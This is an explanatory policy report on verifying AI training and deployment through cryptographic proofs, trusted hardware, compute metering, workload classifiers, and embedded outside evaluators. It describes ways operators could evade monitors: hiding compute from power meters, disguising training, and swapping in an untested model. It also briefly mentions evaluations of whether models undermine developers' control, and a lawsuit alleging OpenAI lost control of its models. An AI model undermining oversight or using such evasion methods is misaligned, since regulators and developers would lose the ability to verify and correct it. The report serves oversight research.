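For example, suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where A, B and C are grids of numbers with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns each. Calculating C in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. A verifier can instead choose a column r of 5,000 random numbers and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes only 75 million. If C contains an error, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the developer didn't know r when it calculated C.

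A verifier who isn't allowed to see the model can't check the computation by multiplying its matrices, so the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code like a hash that prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then writes the whole computation as a long list of equations and proves that they all hold by answering random challenges about them. In a zero-knowledge proof, the answers reveal nothing except that the claim is true.

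The equations can describe training, inference or a test. A proof of training shows that a committed model came from running a declared training program on committed data. A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a particular answer to a particular prompt.

### Proving training

Proofs of training have worked only for small models or small changes to larger ones. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen (2024) could prove training for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about 10 million parameters. Proving one training step took 882 seconds, and checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years.

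*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced the work by covering only fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Proving one training step took about 17 or 31 seconds, depending on how many weights the developer added. Proving ten thousand steps would take roughly two to four days, and a laptop could check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. The method might be practical for some fine-tuning jobs, but it doesn't cover training the original model.

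Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves how well a finished model does on text that an auditor chooses. It doesn't prove the training itself, despite having "proof of training" in its name. The developer commits to the weights before seeing the text, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. The auditor could use this to measure, for instance, how likely the model is to refuse harmful requests.

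Liang and colleagues report proving times for 512 tokens of 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. A 500-question test of the larger model would take about 18 hours if each question needed its own 131-second proof. These figures are uncertain because the team timed the separate parts of the calculation on made-up data and added up the results, rather than timing a complete proof for a real model.

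### Proving answers from larger models

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. In 2024, zkLLM could prove a 13-billion-parameter model's output for 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes (*Toward Web 4.0*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41–50 times as long as the inference itself and cost about 6 cents.

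FlashProve, which Anthropic released at about the same time, works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 401 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different system, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds more. The table compares these systems, which ran on different hardware.

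| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10 million | 882 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Inference, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds (estimate) | Yes, in the full design |
| Sable (2026) | A whole reply, 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | No |
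| FlashProve (2026) | One token after 1,024 | 401 billion | 58.8 seconds | Yes |

Proving one token is enough for a multiple-choice question. Solberg says FlashProve can handle about 111 tokens per second when proving 24 windows of text together. At that speed, a test with 500 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes on one H100. For written answers, FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply, but under a looser standard than for a single token.

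Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and where the model stops, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few of the model's numbers, and someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out all the weights, so Solberg recommends the present version only for models with public weights. The proofs are also large, at 135 MiB for a 4,096-token sequence. An auditor could handle the roughly 70 gigabytes from a 500-question test, but a company couldn't send a proof with every answer.

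Both systems prove computations by a modified version of the model. Solberg used exact whole-number arithmetic to avoid the rounding noise that makes ordinary inference hard to reproduce. The modified Qwen2.5-32B gave the highest probability to the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its MMLU score fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. FlashProve's version of Llama differed from the original on 7–9% of tokens in the tests Solberg cites.

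Methods that need less computation usually provide a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all intermediate results and then reveals the values along a path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove inference for Llama-2-7B. But the verifier examines only part of the calculation, and the proof has to include some of the weights. In *Maverick*, the server does no extra work, and the user's computer checks the answers using 3.3 gigabytes of stored data for a 400-gigabyte model. Somebody has to prepare that data from the weights beforehand.

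*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes systems for proving inference as early-stage infrastructure that can't yet replace ordinary services. These systems are much further from being able to prove frontier training runs. If proving a training run took only 40 times as much computing as the run itself, a developer that trained on 38,000 H100s for 90 days would need 1.5 million H100s for another 90 days to produce the proof. The true multiple would probably be higher, since training involves more kinds of calculation than inference.

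### Whom the verifier has to trust

The three approaches have very different costs because they require trust in different things.

| | Trusted execution environment | FlexHEG | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier mainly trusts | The chip maker | The sealed enclosure and its supply chain | The mathematics and the checking software |
| If the operator can break into the chip | A signature may be false | The keys should erase themselves | The proof is still valid |
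| Measured cost | About 1–3% for well-tuned inference, 10–13% for training on one server | None yet | 41–50 times the inference, for Sable |

A domestic regulator might trust Nvidia or Amazon, and would then have little reason to pay for a cryptographic proof. A government checking a rival's data center probably wouldn't trust the rival's chip maker, and neither side has a flexHEG to use instead. The government could use a proof for a short, important test, where 40 times the cost of inference is still small.

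It is reasonable to trust the mathematics, since Solberg estimates that forging a Sable proof would take on the order of 2<sup>103</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make. Mistakes in the software are a more realistic worry. A computer has checked the mathematical argument for the FlashProve protocol, but the programs that implement it have only had ordinary testing.

A user who checks a Sable proof must also meet three other conditions. The commitment to the weights must come from a public registry or the user's own calculation, because a server that supplied its own commitment could commit to a different model. The user must contribute to the random seed, or the server could choose one that produced a convenient answer. The user must also see the entire text given to the model. If the server added hidden instructions at the beginning, the proof would cover a conversation the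 user didn't know about.

### The tested model and the deployed model

A valid proof of a safety test applies only to the weights that were tested. A developer could test a safe model, publish a valid proof of its score, and serve a different model to customers.

This could also happen by accident. Companies update their models often, and any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the old score no longer applies, even if the change was tiny. A regulator would have to decide which changes require a new test. Testing every version might be impractical, but exempting small changes could allow fine-tuning that makes a model dangerous.

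Connecting the test with the service requires another check of the model while it answers customers, which Schnabl and colleagues perform with a second enclave. Before serving users, the enclave retrieves the signed test result from the public log, hashes the model that the company has loaded, and shuts down if the hashes don't match. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the test score, so a user can confirm that the answer came from the tested model.

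Cryptographic proofs can make the same connection if the test and the answer refer to the same commitment. For Sable, this means the company must serve the whole-number version of the model, not the ordinary one. Solberg built software to do this. It ran slightly faster than an ordinary 8-bit version when serving one user at a time, but at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32 users at once.

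Proving every answer would be too expensive for most services, but a regulator could check a sample. The company would sign a hash of each answer as it sent it, and the regulator would later choose some answers at random and ask for proofs of them. As with re-running segments of training, about 300 checks would probably catch a company that used another model for 1% of its answers, provided the company couldn't predict which answers would be checked.

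A model with the same weights as the tested one can still behave differently, because a company can give it different hidden instructions or connect it to tools that were not part of the test. The regulator would have to specify the instructions and tools when it approved the test and include them in the signed statement. Like re-running, these checks can't rule out undeclared work, such as a more capable, untested model that only the developer's own researchers use.

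## What each kind of evidence costs, and when it is proportionate

A provider that already bills customers for chip time can meter their compute at almost no extra cost, but some of the equipment rival states would need to verify each other's computation in detail doesn't exist yet. The table compares the costs of the three sources of evidence. "Measured" means someone ran the method and recorded the result, "estimated" means someone calculated or judged it, and "unknown" means nobody appears to have published a figure.

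| | Resource metering | Workload classification | Detailed verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment | None for billing records (estimated); tamper-resistant meters (price unknown) | None for standard telemetry (measured); outside probes (price unknown) | Trusted clusters and network taps (price unknown); new chips at $30,000 each (estimated) |
| Running overhead | None for billing records (estimated) | None noticeable for telemetry (measured); 1,200–5,300% for a detailed profiler (measured) | 10–13% for training in protected hardware (measured); about 3% to re-run a sample (estimated) |
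| Staff and site access | 20 minutes to report a training run (estimated) | No site visits for telemetry (estimated); physical access and probably constant monitoring for probes (estimated) | Guards or inspectors at a shared site (numbers unknown) |
| Secrets exposed | Size and timing of a customer's work (estimated) | Type of work (measured); possibly the model's architecture if readings are very fine (measured) | Code, data and weights, unless hardware or cryptography hides them (estimated) |
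| Time to deploy | Available now (estimated) | Available now if customers cooperate (estimated); unknown for hostile operators | One to five years from 2024 for re-running work under a treaty (estimated) |
| Who pays | Providers and developers, under American proposals (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown |

### What reporting rules and equipment cost

The best published figures are for paperwork. In the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department estimated that its January 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers would cost firms between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-time costs spread over ten years. The range is wide mainly because the Department didn't know how many firms the rule would cover. It expected the rule to affect about 25 core providers directly, but its upper estimate included almost 2,000 resellers of telecommunications services, according to Morrison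 Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The average cost per firm also differs, from about $11,000 in the lower estimate to about $86,000 in the upper one.

The Department estimated that a firm would need 274 hours to get started, then an average of 20 minutes to verify and record each customer's identity and about the same to report a foreign customer's training run. It put the government's own cost at $409,200, but the figures it says it multiplied (500 notifications, two officials, ten hours each, $102.30 an hour) give about $1.02 million.

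The Department's September 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters covered far fewer firms. Companies would have sent a short notice and then answered detailed questions within 30 days. The Department estimated that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). With 15 companies, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $67,000, roughly a thousandth of what a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost at 2024 prices.

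Neither estimate includes any independent measurement of compute, so both are essentially prices for self-reporting.

Prices for verification equipment are scarce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives one for replacing chips whose security features turn out to be flawed. Replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-center GPUs as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Such flaws are common. By Intel's count, in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the features that Intel and AMD use to protect data and verify software on their chips. Operators could avoid replacing their chips by attaching taps or sensors to them, but most of these devices still have to be designed and made.

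### When a count costs more than a test

Metering is the cheapest source of evidence when an honest provider measures a customer's use. But if the operator is hostile, reliable metering can cost more than checking a single test in detail.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation an outside power meter could fail to rule out. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total work. But the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An honest job might therefore use more or less energy, and the verifier has to allow for the difference:

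*most hidden operations = energy the verifier can't account for ÷ least energy per hidden operation*

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The team measured the energy figures on Nvidia A100s and expressed the upper bound on hidden work as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The bound was 1.16 in the worst case, and it can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some formats than in others. It combines several worst cases that an operator might not be able to achieve all at once, but the team also found that an operator could hide a share of at least 0.41. The bound fell to 0.059 only under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work.

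If those shares also applied to a cluster of 40,000 H100s over 90 days, a power meter alone could miss at least 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even the tightest bound would allow 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> undetected operations, more than the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. To reach that bound, the verifier would already have to re-run work, which is a form of detailed verification. The alternative, protecting the chips' own counters from their owner, would require tamper-resistant hardware throughout the cluster.

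Verifying a single test takes much less. At about 6 cents per proof, Solberg's Sable system could prove a model's answers to 500 questions for about $30 of computing, as long as the model's weights were public. Writing the questions and paying an auditor would probably cost far more. The proofs wouldn't show how much compute the developer had used, but a regulator who only wanted to check a test score wouldn't need to know that.

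Classification can also require work from the operator, in addition to equipment. Kimpson built a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like from the current a chip draws, then flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of recording windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, without having any examples of training, disguised or not. However, it needed a complete record of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor flagged 99.97% of declared idle time. An operator would have to record every kind of permitted work, and probably make new recordings whenever its work changed much.

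### What measurements reveal

Billing records contain very little information about a model, but they show when a company started a large project and roughly how big it was, which a competitor would like to know. Once-a-second telemetry adds some information about the type of work, but does not reveal the weights or the training data.

Finer physical signals can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from such signals, and others who reconstructed users' text by detecting which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. This is possible because the text determines which parts process each token. Most of this research was about ways to steal information, but an inspector's sensor might pick up similar signals.

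Sampling rates therefore affect privacy as well as accuracy. The table shows how much data different readings would produce, assuming 4 bytes per telemetry reading and 2 bytes per probe sample.

| Readings | Samples per second per chip | Data per chip per day | Data from 40,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard telemetry | 9 | 3 megabytes | 0.12 terabytes |
| Current probe, keeping one sample in 256 | 39,000 | 7 gigabytes | 270 terabytes |
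| Current probe, keeping every sample | 10 million | 1.7 terabytes | 69,000 terabytes |

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still about 95% accurate at the lower probe rate. Storing every sample would take 256 times as much space and raise accuracy by about two percentage points, and the regulator would hold recordings that might expose a company's secrets or its users' conversations. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only the classifier's accuracy at lower rates, not how much recordings at those rates would still reveal about a model, so lowering the rate reduces the risk by an unknown amount.

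The verifier can also limit what leaves the site. A computer beside the sensors could classify each recording, pass on only the result, and delete the original after a short appeal period. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping the devices off the internet and physically limiting how much data they can send. These precautions matter most for probes and network taps, because a device that can read a model closely enough to check it might also be used to steal it.

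### Suitability, necessity and balance

Courts in Europe and elsewhere use a test of proportionality to decide whether a government measure interferes too much with people's rights. It has three parts:

- Suitability: can the measure help to achieve its aim?
- Necessity: would a less intrusive measure work just as well?
- Balance: are the benefits large enough to justify the harm?

A measure can pass one part of the proportionality test and fail another. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecommunications companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and where. The Court found the law suitable because the records could help to fight serious crime. But it also found that the law went beyond what was strictly necessary, because it covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to crime. A law that made providers keep detailed readings on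 every customer's chips could face a similar challenge if those readings revealed information about people.

Heim and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already affects how compute providers handle data. The regulation protects people rather than companies, so a company's total chip-hours would usually fall outside it. It would cover the names of account holders and owners, as well as users' conversations if someone could recover them from the readings. The regulation requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary, and use it only for compatible purposes. A provider that collected personal data for billing would generally need a legal basis, such as a specific law, to use it for AI oversight.

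### An escalation scheme

The three parts of the test support a scheme in which most customers face only the least intrusive measure:

1. Providers count the compute of every customer above a certain size.
2. They classify workloads only for customers large enough to exceed a legal threshold.
3. A verifier checks details only if there is a specific reason for suspicion or the work is especially risky.

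For the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a provider might start counting operations when a customer rents about 650 H100s for 90 days, because that many could reach the threshold at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It might start classifying the work at about 3,800 H100s, the number needed at a more realistic 34% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. For rentals between those sizes, it could check actual utilization before looking at the type of work. It would also have to count longer rentals and the customer's use of other providers toward the threshold.

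Counting is suitable because it can clear most customers, and it hardly intrudes, since the provider already has the records. Classifying every customer's workloads would fail the necessity test, because a customer with 50 chips can't reach the threshold in 90 days whatever the chips are doing. Classification is easier to justify for large customers, because a count can't distinguish one large training run from running a popular chatbot.

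Only detailed verification, the most intrusive measure, is suitable for rules on training data or safety tests. A regulator could go straight to it, but should limit it to the fact in question. For example, someone checking whether a model was trained on genetic sequences doesn't need to see its users' conversations.

### A customer with 40,000 H100s

Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days and declares that it is using them all for inference.

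The provider starts with its billing records. At 34% utilization, the chips would perform about 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, slightly more than the Californian threshold and ten times the European one. The count can't rule out a large training run, so the provider has grounds to look at the type of work. It has no reason yet to think the customer lied.

Next, the provider runs a classifier on once-a-second telemetry from its own machines. The 90 days of readings would take up about 11 terabytes. Suppose 36,000 chips fit the declaration and 4,000 appear to be training throughout. If all 4,000 were training a single model, they could have performed about 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the European threshold. Most flags are false when violations are rare, so the provider asks the customer for an explanation before telling the regulator anything.

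The customer replies that the 4,000 chips are summarizing very long documents, which can make inference resemble training. The provider can check this against network traffic without reading any documents. It finds that these chips exchange a lot of data with one another and very little with the outside world, which contradicts the explanation and gives the provider a specific reason for suspicion. The other 36,000 chips exchange data constantly with outside users, as a chatbot service would, so the provider has no reason to examine them further.

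The last step should determine whether the 4,000 chips trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The customer now admits to some training but says it fine-tuned ten unrelated models, each with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A verifier could ask for the training records and check whether each job started from the weights the customer claims. Re-running a random 3% of the work on a trusted cluster would take the equivalent of 120 H100s for 90 days. If the records support the customer's account, the provider closes the case and deletes the detailed readings. If they don't, the regulator can investigate the false declaration.

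If the customer owned the cluster, it could falsify the telemetry, so the verifier might want outside probes. Covering all 40,000 chips would be hard to justify when fewer might be enough. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days would occupy just under 10% of the cluster, so probes on 30 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. This assumes that the owner can't find out which chips have probes and the probes recognize training when it occurs.

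### Surveillance and purpose creep

Critics could object that a provider watching its customers on a government's behalf is conducting surveillance, even if it never reads their code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* supports verification but warns that, if badly restrained, it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. The main safeguard it proposes is to oversee only uses of thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt nearly all individuals and most companies.

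Classifiers have worked well with coarse readings of ordinary workloads, which supports this reply. The reply is less convincing for operators who might cheat, because each clever way to disguise a workload gives the verifier a reason to want finer readings or access to the code. The operators under the most suspicion would therefore have to reveal the most, including some who had done nothing wrong.

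Another worry is purpose creep, in which a government collects data for one purpose and later uses it for another. The September 2024 reporting proposal had several purposes from the start, since officials wanted to learn about dangerous abilities and safety tests and also to decide whether to stimulate the development of models for the defense industry. The law would have kept companies' answers confidential unless the President decided that withholding them was contrary to national defense, but it gave companies little protection against other uses within the government.

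Heim and colleagues point out that governments already require compute providers to report child sexual abuse material and sometimes to restrict extremist content. They present these duties as precedents for AI oversight, but a critic could cite them as evidence that duties accumulate once a provider can observe its customers. A law can reduce this risk by listing permitted uses, setting a deletion date and giving customers a way to complain. If hardware could also shut down a customer's chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve each use of that power.

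### Burdens on smaller firms

Smaller providers also objected to the January 2024 proposal. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, said that the rule ignored how little information some providers have about their customers. Most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses, so it had an interest in opposing the rule, but the government's figures support part of its case. The government estimated that starting a program would take 274 hours, which is about 2.7% of the annual working time of a firm with five employees but only 0.03% for one with 500.

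The Department decided against exempting small firms because attackers could have used an exempt firm's servers to reach the wider network. That argument makes sense for hacking but is much weaker for oversight of frontier training, since a small provider may not have enough chips to train a frontier model.

The proposal tried to adjust the burden to the firm. A provider's identification program had to suit its size, products and risks, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*. But this flexibility left providers uncertain, because the Department could find a program inadequate even if it met every specific requirement. A small firm without its own lawyers might prefer a clear size limit to a flexible standard.

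Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have a limited effect on competition, because it would cover only very large providers and customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 2024 estimate supports this, since the Department described all the companies that might exceed its thresholds as well-resourced. Open-source projects may be an exception. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that these projects don't fit easily into rules written for a single owner. If several groups contribute compute to one model, the rule has to specify who adds up the total and who reports it.

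### Missed risks below the threshold

Like compute thresholds, an escalation scheme that starts with a count can miss capable models that need less compute. ITIF also raised this weakness of thresholds.

Regulators could lower the limit, but enforcement would become harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well measures in eight proposals for international agreements would work as the compute needed for a violation fell. It concludes that states could still monitor known sites, at greater expense, but that finding hidden ones would eventually become infeasible.

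Even fairly large data centers can be hard to find. Satellites can reliably find those that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At 34% utilization, 10,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 34 days. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from public records, linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but located the facilities of only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large sites, so a government could probably find more by using permits, informants and intelligence agencies.

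Some dangerous projects may be far too small to find by counting chips. About 38 H100s could reach the revoked American threshold for biological models, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, in 90 days. To find such a project, providers would have to monitor every customer who rented a few dozen chips. A narrower rule could require developers to declare when they train biological models and let a verifier check a sample of the declared projects. It would miss developers who declared nothing, but it wouldn't affect the many customers who use the same number of chips for something else.

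## How demands for evidence affect cooperation

A regulator needs the developer and the compute provider to supply evidence about a training run. The developer knows what it trained, and the provider knows which chips it rented out and for how long, but both have reasons to withhold this information. The developer wants to protect its methods from competitors, and the provider doesn't want to lose a customer that may spend hundreds of millions of dollars. If the regulator asks for too much, either may stop cooperating.

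### The provider as intermediary

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four jobs. Providers protect models and data from theft, record who used how much compute, check customers' identities and some facts about their work, and can cut off customers who break the rules. For example, a provider could refuse chips to a developer without a required license.

The main argument for this arrangement is that the provider's records don't come from the developer. A regulator could also supervise the few large providers more easily than it could inspect every developer. And the regulator would see less, because the provider could pass on a total or a warning and keep the underlying readings.

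Governments already use private companies this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. Banks have to know who their customers are, keep records, and report payments that look like money laundering.

Comparing compute providers to banks works well for identity checks but less well for handling suspicious activity. A bank can see a payment's amount, sender and recipient, while a provider sees power draw and network traffic, which it often can't interpret without asking the customer to explain. In many countries, banks aren't even allowed to tell a customer that they have filed a report.

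### Too many reports

Research on banks suggests that a duty to report suspicions can produce too many reports. In a 2011 article, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts modelled a bank that pays a fine if it fails to report a payment that turns out to be money laundering, while an unnecessary report costs it very little. As the fine rises, the bank reports less suspicious payments, until investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. Takáts found that American data were consistent with this model. He suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

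The same thing could happen with workload classifiers. In the earlier example of 1,000 jobs, 10 of them undeclared training, the classifier produced about 10 correct flags and 30 false ones. Suppose a provider fears a large fine for missing a run and switches to the looser setting, which gave 10 correct flags and 99 false ones. A regulator with enough staff to investigate 40 jobs would find all 10 training jobs under the original setting but only about 4 under the looser one.

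The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. That figure understates how useful the reports are, since investigators can search them without contacting the bank.

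The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that complying with these rules cost each of them between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. The cost was about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and under 1% at the three largest. Some banks have also closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking them was too expensive. A compute provider might turn away a small foreign laboratory for the same reason.

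This evidence comes from banks. There is no comparable record for AI, because the American proposal to make compute providers report foreign customers' training runs never became a final rule. Providers would have one advantage over banks, since very few of their customers rent enough chips to matter. A regulator could also reduce over-reporting by letting the provider question the customer first and asking for a report only if the answer didn't fit the records.

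### Companies that would check themselves

The intermediary role makes little sense when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google and Meta run their own data centers, and other leading developers have close partnerships with the firms that supply their compute. If Google's cloud division found a suspicious training run by Google's AI researchers, reporting it would mean reporting its own company.

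Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, so that a company can't escape them by failing to list itself as a customer. That closes a legal loophole but doesn't make the records more independent. Their other remedies are outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and direct inspection.

Outside scrutiny could start with records that the company doesn't control. The chip maker knows how many chips it sold, and the electricity supplier knows how much power the site uses. A cluster of 38,000 H100s would need about 50 megawatts, which is hard to overlook. These records would help a regulator notice an undeclared cluster, but they give only a rough idea of what a declared cluster was used for.

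Whistleblower schemes depend on employees feeling safe enough to talk. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report, OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Employees who share that fear are less likely to report a hidden training run, whoever is right about the dismissals.

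A third remedy is to put outsiders inside the company permanently. Bank regulators do this at the largest banks. Anthropic likened its arrangement with an outside evaluator to that practice, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. However, bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas the evaluators are at Anthropic because the company invited them.

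### Reassurance and its side effects

Good evidence could make cooperation among developers easier. Suppose two companies would each delay a large training run for six months if the other did the same. If each has only the other's word, going ahead is the safer commercial choice. If providers could confirm that neither had used enough compute for such a run, both could wait with less commercial risk. An honest developer would also benefit, because it could prove it had followed a rule.

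The effect of demands for evidence on cooperation is still mostly theoretical. There seems to be no documented case of a developer slowing down because it had evidence about a rival's compute. The nearest example is from September 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to match Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators. This suggests one company's public commitment can prompt another's, but it involved promises rather than evidence.

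The possible harms are also partly observed and partly inferred:

- **Exposed secrets.** Researchers have recovered model details and users' text from physical signals, but only in experiments. No regulator has used physical sensors to oversee AI, so nobody knows how often information would leak in practice.
- **Customers moving abroad.** The Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries couldn't buy them at home, so their example shows that large customers can move, but not that record-keeping would make them do so. Heim and colleagues worry that it might, and that American providers could lose foreign governments as customers.
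- **Less disclosure.** Developers published less about their training in 2025 than in 2024. Competition could explain this as well as regulation could. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a series of incidents in which the company had allegedly lost control of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Other developers might conclude that they should write less down, though there is no evidence yet that they have.

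The risk of driving customers away is probably smallest for frontier training. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers worldwide can support it, so customers have few alternatives, and an agreement among the countries that host those providers would leave even fewer. Customers who need only a few hundred chips have much more choice. A high threshold would therefore affect fewer companies, and those companies would find it harder to switch providers.

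Developers may also become more open with a few outsiders while publishing less. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators access to internal information and lets them publish their conclusions. The public then has to rely on the evaluators' judgment for facts it can't check itself.

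### What developers accepted in 2026

In July 2026, the signatories of an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research needed to build their successors. These tools would need a count of the compute used for automated research and a way to recognize that research. Recognizing it is difficult because an AI system that writes code or plans an experiment is doing inference, as it does for other tasks. Detailed verification would probably be necessary.

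In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models. As a first step, he promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. On October 15, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company laptops and access to internal systems.

METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the report and written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

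The second review covers automated AI development, and METR also saw extensive unpublished data for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This public disagreement shows that METR was doing more than endorsing the company's account.

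OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

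The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for Apollo at OpenAI. The details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Apollo's statements as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
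|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material needed to test agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI chooses the employees, and Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
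| Approval to publish | Not required | Not required for conclusions, but statements from employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and gives it credit for acting voluntarily, but he argues that its terms fall short of Altman's promise of access like an employee's. The terms in the table support his complaint, because an evaluator limited to certain models and periods can test the company's claims about those models but is less likely to come across something the company never mentioned.

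Both evaluators have the right to tell readers what they could not check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement. Disclosing the gaps makes a limited report much more useful, because a regulator can then ask about them.

These arrangements allow detailed verification, in which people examine records, data and models directly, but they don't include an independent count of operations. METR's staff could in principle compare Anthropic's internal compute records with its public statements, but those records would still be the company's own. An evaluator with broad access might hear about an undeclared project from colleagues, whereas re-running a declared project would never reveal it. In this respect, broad access works like the interviews and whistleblower programs among the six layers of verification described earlier.

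Money could affect the evaluators' independence. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and pays for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

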